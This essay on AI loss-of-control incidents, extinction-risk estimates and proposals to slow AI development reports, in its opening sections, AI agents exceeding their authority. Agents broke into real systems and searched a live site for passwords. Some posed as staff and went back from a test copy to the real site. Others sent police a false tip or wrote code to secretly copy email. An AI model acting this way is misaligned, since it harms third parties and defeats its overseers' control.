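In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during outside tests and entered real computer systems three times. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that the company had deliberately run the models without their normal cybersecurity safeguards, and that mistakes in setting up the tests contributed to the incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

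People had removed protections or left an opening by mistake in these cases, so they are mostly evidence about the environment. They also suggest that a model given a hacking task may continue beyond the limits of the test. They do not show that it would defeat careful containment, and there are too few incidents to estimate how often it would try.

The problem extends beyond one company. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that in May a Google Gemini model breached three companies, in June an OpenAI agent accessed an Australian government portal for health statistics, and in July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false anonymous tip about a murder. Shared training methods may therefore explain this conduct, though each incident could also have its own cause.

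In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. This suggests that the tendency to exceed those limits had survived in a newer model two months after the July breach. The decision also shows that a company can still restrict where a model operates by refusing to release it. The test results are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the model is, because exceeding its authority could mean anything from editing one file too many to attacking another company. Shelving a release also does little about what a model might do inside the company, where the July breach began.

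An experiment in October shows how much instructions can affect what agents do. The research company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. Nobody told them to attack anything. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics test, for administrators' passwords and private records, and some posed as staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised it as a copy and went back to the real one.

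Epoch AI gave the agents a channel for contacting its staff and a decoy service to probe. In three hours, Epoch AI received 487 messages and 36,411 requests. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The agents had been ordered never to give up, so this is poor evidence of what such agents do unprompted, but many ordinary employers might give an agent a similar order.

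Sometimes even the developer is unsure why an AI system misbehaves. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspects that this unsafe behaviour came from a safety measure, namely training meant to help models resist hidden instructions planted by attackers.

People can also mistake ordinary technical failures for loss of control. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation authority had technical failures in November, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. Investigators found a capacity problem, a software bug and a faulty router installation. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect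 loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. Both episodes support her argument, since OpenAI took days to notice a real breach and Mullin took seriously a possibility that nobody had found evidence for.

### Super or distorted

Daron Acemoglu draws a different lesson from the July breach. In a September article for Project Syndicate, which Social Europe republished as *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, he says he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He thinks the companies are producing "distorted intelligence".

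AI developers improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring well on some measure, such as user approval, finished tasks or test results. Acemoglu suspects that each new round of training teaches the model to pursue another narrow score and distorts its other behaviour in unpredictable ways. He compares the AI in the breach to a supercar with an excellent engine but no working steering or brakes, whereas the usual reading treats it as a supercar that wants to take the wheel from its driver. He recommends scoring models on simpler measures that are harder to cheat, and restricting models to a single field such as legal work.

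METR's findings fit this account well, since the agents were trying to get a good score on a test. But Acemoglu admits that nobody can be sure what repeated training does inside such complex models. His remedy would also be difficult to apply to hacking, because skill at that narrow task makes an agent hard to contain.

He also asks whose objectives AI should serve, because the interests of AI companies' leaders differ from those of American workers and of people in poor countries. He wants to keep this question separate from the problem of rogue AI, since making AI controllable would not decide who controls it.

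The economist Joshua Gans replied to Acemoglu in October that the danger was always intelligence that is "super AND distorted" (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else. Such a machine would be distorted in exactly Acemoglu's sense, and dangerous because it was also extremely capable. Gans seems right on this point, because a badly chosen goal explains why a system might work against people but not how capable it will become.

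Gans disagrees more deeply about the remedy. He thinks confining AI to safe fields would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. He is optimistic because people have learned to live with each other's distortions, and he would rather deal with problems after they appear. Societies have handled most technologies this way, and it would probably work for a chatbot that flatters its users. But it works only if people can still correct the mistake, which they could not do after an irreversible loss of control. AI systems with distorted aims can also work in groups of 700, around the clock, and share everything they learn, which people with distorted aims rarely can.

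### Does AI need a will to dominate?

Yann LeCun doubts that intelligence leads to a wish for power. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American in 2019 that humans want to dominate because they evolved as social animals competing for survival, and that machines have no such history. Their argument is a good answer to films in which a computer comes to resent its makers, but it applies less easily to the July breach. The agents in that case attacked a company because it seemed useful for passing a test, and nothing METR reported depends on their having a survival instinct or wanting to rule anyone.

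LeCun also doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, people may continue to contain such agents, as they did in July, though at growing expense.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that people who fear extinction ignore what AI might prevent. The same systems that could help design a deadly virus could help design a vaccine, and AI might also protect people from asteroids or climate change. Delaying these benefits is a real drawback of going slowly, but the benefits do not make the danger smaller, and people can rely on them only if they stay in control of the systems that produce them.

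Some critics focus on who benefits from the fear. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes a story technology leaders tell, in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can keep people safe from it. A company can profit from seeming both dangerous and indispensable. That motive is a reason to discount executives' predictions, but it does not explain the July breach, which outside investigators examined and which damaged OpenAI's reputation.

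### Where the probabilities come from

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He adds in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that this is his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from today's models low. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect an unprecedented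 catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, according to the institute's *The Problem* (2024).

An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire by counting fires. Nobody can do that for human extinction, so these numbers summarise a person's judgement about a chain of events that has never happened. The following invented example uses the three conditions, with the last column but one covering both the opportunities people give AI and their attempts to stop it:

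| | AI becomes capable enough | It then works against people | People then fail to stop it | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 90% | 75% | 75% | 51% |
| Unsure | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10.5% |
| Sceptical | 40% | 10% | 5% | 0.2% |

The worried person's overall estimate is about 250 times the sceptic's, although their answers to any one question differ at most 15-fold. Moderate disagreements multiply, which helps explain why informed people can reach such different estimates. Estimating the chance of extinction would take another step, since people could lose control of AI and survive.

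In support of the first step, Irving argues that an AI system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordination between agents (*Media Monitor*, 2026). He argues that companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these. The July agents showed a good deal of skill in hacking and in planning and coordination, and some interest in concealment. The breach offers much less evidence about whether AI would use such skills to kill people.

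Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* quotes him as saying that he used to put the risk somewhere between 10% and 90%, felt unable to be more exact, and decided that the honest course was to take the middle. His 50% estimate therefore reflects how little anyone knows, and it depends on the range he started with. Someone who started with 0.1% to 50% could report 25% by taking the simple average, or about 2% by taking the geometric mean, which is the midpoint in terms of ratios.

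Irving expects his estimate to stay between 10% and 90% until humanity has either survived or not. So even a year without incidents would probably not reassure him much. This is consistent with his view that the main disputes will not be settled in time, but it makes his estimate hard to test. Another reason for caution is that people who already worry about AI are more likely to choose careers in AI safety, though those careers also give them a closer view of the systems than most of their critics have.

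A rough estimate may still be enough to act on. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for AI safety because he did not know how worried he should be. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average, since more than eight billion people are alive. The 0.1 is hypothetical, and nobody knows whether their work would achieve it. But one can do the calculation without choosing between Hubinger's 10% and Irving's 50%.

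## Whether slowing AI development would help people adapt

People can support slowing AI development as a way to act on such a risk without agreeing on how large it is. Many advocates hope it would also give people time to adjust their jobs, laws and habits. But firms could keep adopting existing models during a pause, so it would do less to prevent job displacement than loss of control.

### What extra time could do

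A long, moderate slowdown would help legislators more than a short halt, provided they use the extra time. If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in the three years a major law can take. A six-month pause would cut that to about 181-fold, while halving the pace for all three years would cut it to about 23-fold. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Slowing AI would help little if these institutions then took twice as long to act.

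A pause in training would protect jobs less, because most large organisations have barely begun to reorganise their work around existing models and could continue doing so for years. It would at least make the threat to jobs easier to predict. A student choosing between accounting and nursing could judge the threat to each from what current models do, and expect that judgement to hold until she graduated, if the pause lasted that long.

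Companies can make chatbots less flattering without a pause, by changing how existing models respond. Extra time would mainly help researchers who study how AI affects its users. They can measure a technology's effects only after people have lived with it, and by then the technology has changed. The Danish data on chatbots and earnings, for example, end in December 2024.

Slowing AI development looks most useful for reducing the risk of losing control of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave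 them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities and they spent that time on alignment.

Slowing AI development would help prevent gradual disempowerment only if people used the time to secure legal claims on AI's profits while employers and governments still needed their work.

### Automation that outruns retraining

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023) describes conditions in which the usual economic advice, to let firms install machines as fast as they like and compensate the workers who lose out, is wrong. In the paper's model, displaced workers take a long time to move to other occupations and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime.

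Suppose automation costs a clerk $20,000 this year while she retrains, but gains her $30,000 in five years through better pay and cheaper goods. If she could borrow the $20,000 at 5% interest, she would repay about $25,500 and still be better off. But banks rarely lend to unemployed people based on what they might earn in a new career. So she has to cut her spending by $20,000 now, perhaps by giving up her home, and the later gain may not make up for that.

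A firm deciding when to automate weighs its own costs and savings over time at ordinary interest rates. It doesn't take into account that its former workers lose income early on, when they can't borrow. Beraja and Zorzi show that firms therefore automate too fast even from the standpoint of efficiency, so a government with no interest in reducing inequality would still want to slow them down with a tax.

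In the 2022 version of the model, Beraja and Zorzi found that the best policy would lengthen the half-life of automation, the time it takes to get halfway to completion, from 20 years to 47 and raise welfare by about 4%. The tax would end after roughly 40 years, once the displaced workers had found other jobs or retired, because younger people can train for occupations that machines are less likely to take over. They also found important gains from slowing automation where the government already provided generous social insurance, but this reason for slowing it would disappear if a government could fully replace the missing loans.

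The model supports slowing the installation of machines, which a pause in training does not do. A tax on automation applies to the software a firm buys this year. The 20-year figure comes from research on earlier kinds of automation, and if AI got halfway in five years, many more people would have to retrain at once. The argument also depends on those people having other work to move into. If machines can eventually do every task, slower automation gives the clerk more years of wages but no new career.

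### Harms that nobody can undo

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as AI while people are still learning how harmful it is. In their model, the technology raises productivity wherever firms use it, but it may cause a disaster, and some sectors could not then return to their old ways of working. They conclude that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up as years pass without a disaster, since that is some evidence that the technology is safe.

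An example with invented numbers shows why waiting can be better even when a technology is probably safe. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing society a benefit of 100, and a 20% chance of doing irreversible harm of 300. Adopting it at once is worth 20 on average (80% of 100, minus 20% of 300). If a year of research would show whether it is safe, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 90, waiting is worth 72 (80% of 90). But if people could withdraw a harmful technology after it had done only 30 in damage, adopting at once would be worth 74, slightly more than waiting.

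Delay makes the most sense for harms that people can't reverse, such as a permanent loss of control over AI. Job loss is only partly reversible. An office can rehire, but a 60-year-old it laid off may never work again.

Acemoglu and Lensman also conclude that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. In that case, each year of progress increases the harm that a mistake could cause.

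All of this assumes that people learn something while they wait. If they learn nothing in the example above, the choice is between 20 and zero. Joshua Gans objected in a 2025 article that people discover many harms only by using a technology, which favours adopting it sooner, especially if they can later withdraw it.

A trial may solve this problem. If people use the technology in a tenth of the economy for a year, they risk a tenth of the harm, get a tenth of the first year's benefit, and then know what to do. The trial is worth about 67. This is a good argument for trying AI in a few hospitals before every hospital has it. The argument is weaker for systems that might escape, because a trial limits the damage only if the technology stays where people put it, and OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July.

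### How much risk growth is worth

Charles Jones, who expects weak links to hold back AI's effect on growth for a decade or two, has also asked what chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, measures how well off a person is in a year with a utility function:

*u* = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ ÷ (1 − γ)

Here *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, and *ū* is a constant that sets how much it is worth to be alive at all. The number γ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to her if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. (When γ is exactly 1, the natural logarithm of *c* replaces the second term.)

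Jones sets the value of a year of life at about six years of today's consumption. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and people choose when to switch it off for good. They should keep it on as long as the growth rate is higher than the yearly risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At first they should keep it on, because 10% is more than 6 × 1%. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption. They should switch AI off when that value reaches ten years.

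| γ | Years with AI on | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

With γ at 1, the people in the model accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. Jones calls such models "remarkably unconcerned with existential risk". With γ at 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1 ÷ *c*, which is 6 today and can never reach 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. Someone offered infinite wealth in a single gamble should accept at most a 14% chance of extinction (1 − 6 ÷ 7), and with γ at 3 at most about 8%. These limits are somewhat high because they leave out the growth people could expect without AI.

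Two other assumptions matter as much as γ. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, nobody in the example should switch AI on, whatever their γ. If AI would also cure diseases, people should accept larger risks, because they would be risking years of life to gain years of life. The example also counts only people alive now, and anyone who cares about future generations has a reason to accept less risk.

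Jones assumes a fixed yearly risk, so his example shows when to stop but little about the value of going slowly, which depends on whether safety research lowers the risk. His numbers can still be used to estimate roughly how large a reduction would justify a delay. Someone with γ at 2 and 40 years left to live, who stands to gain unlimited wealth from AI, would lose 1 unit of utility from a year's delay and about 280 (7 × 40) from extinction. The delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. With γ at 1 and a 55-fold rise in consumption, the threshold is about 1 percentage point. Both thresholds are small compared with Hubinger's 10% or Irving's 50%, but nobody has measured how much a year of alignment research lowers the risk.

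### Ten years or ninety days

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a plan for a long delay. In its scenario, the United States and China make an agreement that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project recommends this course but does not predict that it will happen. According to Axios, the plan would slow research, force laboratories to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

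A decade is a long time for alignment research, but the plan would not preserve ordinary working life. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, years before superintelligence arrives. Anyone who wants a slowdown mainly to protect jobs would need a much stricter plan, or one aimed at how firms use AI.

Amodei asks for far less. He says an "extra year or two" would be useful but does not propose fixing that period by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and wait before using a new model to build the next.

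Under this last rule, the most specific, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days after developing it, and a government agency could extend the period. People could study the new model during that time. Anthropic says it will follow a 14-day version of the rule as an experiment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a stricter proposal, a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence.

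| Proposal | Length | Trigger | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | About ten years | Agreement between the United States and China | Both governments, with verification |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days per model, or longer | A significantly more capable model | A government agency, with evaluators inside companies |
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days per model | A model that advances the frontier | Anthropic |
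| Casar–Sanders bill | Permanent | Superintelligence | Federal law |

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026) estimates how long the shorter measures would delay AI development. He projects that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs, and the estimate for the longer wait rests on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Even so, a few months would hardly help an accountant who needs three years to train as a nurse.

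The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He supposes that Claude will go through six more generations once recursive self-improvement takes off, so the waits would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's position to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

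Lifland likes waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what should trigger a limit. Amodei would stop companies from training or using models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power a company may use for AI research. Amodei's rule targets dangerous capabilities directly, but somebody has to judge whether a model is safe, and Lifland thinks the science of assessing risk is too immature to avoid contested decisions. Inspectors could check compliance with a cap by looking at how companies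 use their chips. But a cap would also slow harmless research, and better algorithms would let companies get more out of the same chips.

### What companies and governments did in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

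The delay was partial. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Lifland's model estimates the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, before it paused releases.

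A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Google does not seem to have slowed down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic's evaluators help with verification at one company. But schools and legislatures will find it hard to plan around a delay that each company sets and can end on its own.

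Governments have done less. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September and then signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies. The United States also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's five principles are still an outline. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but to make the principles law they would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further, and that a company should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes, even if it followed the rules.

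### Rivals who carry on

Many people object that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will catch up. Amodei takes this objection seriously. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On these figures, the United States could stay ahead despite the few months' delay that Lifland expects from a waiting period, but an extra year or two would use up its lead.

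Amodei proposes lengthening the US lead over China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, protect models better against theft, and stop unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a better model's answers. These measures might provide more time, but they could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly.

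Lifland thinks people need many years to make superintelligence safe, so he considers an agreement with China almost unavoidable. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American regulation may still be good, although in the Plan A scenario the international deal comes first. Domestic rules would give American negotiators something to offer. They would also show whether inspectors can tell if a company is complying, before two rival governments have to rely on those inspectors.

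Competition with China matters less for job displacement than for loss of control. A Chinese company that trains a stronger model does not force an American hospital to dismiss its receptionists, although it might sell the hospital a cheap system to replace them. A country can slow the use of AI in its own offices without other countries' agreement, as long as the work can't easily move abroad.

### Other costs of going slowly

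A slowdown would also delay cures and other benefits. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die every year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI could have saved them all, which is a very optimistic assumption, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the delay had no effect on that chance, those patients would die without anyone else being saved. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the abundance.

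Gans's point about learning from use is a stronger objection to restricting AI at work than to pausing training. If companies stopped training stronger models, teachers, doctors and programmers could keep learning what current models do well and badly. A ban on using AI in schools would prevent teachers from learning this on the job. Restrictions on use protect jobs most directly, but they are also the most likely to leave people unprepared for AI.

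A pause could make adjustment harder if it ended abruptly. While training was paused, companies would keep buying chips and improving their algorithms, and the first model trained afterwards might be a bigger jump than any before it. People adapt more easily to several small changes than to one large one. This is a good reason to prefer a steady limit over a halt with a fixed end date.

The remaining objection is about who would write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules for frontier laboratories favour companies that can afford large legal teams, and so help the leaders keep out competitors. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before Amodei's essay. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

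Start-ups that build products on other companies' models would escape most of these rules, and a waiting period would set back the leading laboratory more than those behind it. Still, a limit on everyone's computing power could preserve the current ranking of companies, and a company that helped draft the safety thresholds would probably find them easier to meet. Plan A tries to avoid this by spreading power among more companies. Lifland admits that letting a government block models has many huge problems, but he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

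### Help that needs no slowdown

If a worker mainly needs help paying her bills while she retrains, the government can give her money. In an American trial, researchers gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked only one or two hours a week less than a comparison group who received $50 a month. So cash does not seem to make most people stop working, though the trial could not show what happens when jobs disappear. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost over $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of national output.

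Wage insurance costs much less. An American scheme for people over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign competition paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that people eligible for it went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. But wage insurance only helps people who find new work, such as a bookkeeper who takes a job that pays a little less.

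Shared ownership would pay people whether or not they worked. To pay each adult $12,000 a year at a 4% return, a fund would need $300,000 per adult, or about $81 trillion for the whole United States. The government could not buy that much at once, so it would have to build the fund up over decades or accept shares from AI companies in place of some of their taxes. A slowdown would help by giving the fund longer to grow before people depended on it.

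Companies could also build AI that assists workers. When one firm gave about 5,000 customer-service agents an assistant that suggested replies, the agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained about twice as much, according to Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. But a firm whose agents work 15% faster may decide it needs fewer of them. Customer service is also among the AI-exposed occupations in which young people's employment has since fallen. Whether a tool assists people or replaces them depends on its design, but also on how much work there is and what it costs to employ someone.

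Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants to use taxes to change that last factor. American firms can often deduct the cost of robots, while individual income taxes, paid largely on wages, supply more than half of federal revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bill Gates calls for some jobs to be ‘Human Reserved’*. Gates would tax robots and also tokens, the small units in which companies measure and sell AI use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the tax is meant to make replacing people more expensive and to fund help for those who lose their jobs. It resembles Beraja and Zorzi's tax on automation but would be less precise, because it would apply to a nurse who uses AI to write her notes as well as to a program that replaced her.

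Gates also proposes "Human Reserved" jobs, which a society would leave to people even if machines could do them, much as it leaves land undeveloped in a nature reserve. Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) reports that some, perhaps childcare and jury service, would stay human forever. Others would be protected only for as long as the people in them needed it. Gates gives the example of a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction and can't move into health care. This temporary protection closely follows Beraja and Zorzi's reasoning, since it slows displacement for the workers who would find it hardest to retrain and ends when they retire.

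Reserving jobs for people would work best for services that have to be provided locally. A country can keep human childcare workers whatever its neighbours do, but if it reserved factory jobs, it would have to keep out cheaper goods from automated factories abroad. Somebody would also have to decide which jobs to reserve and catch firms that cheated.

Gates told Axios that "in a very extreme form" of the idea, he could imagine reserving 40% of jobs for people at first. This was the most he thought possible, and he said even that figure had been harder to reach than he expected. If machines did everything else and today's workers shared the reserved work equally, each would work two days a week instead of five. To keep their current income, they would need five days' pay for two days' work, or money from another source.
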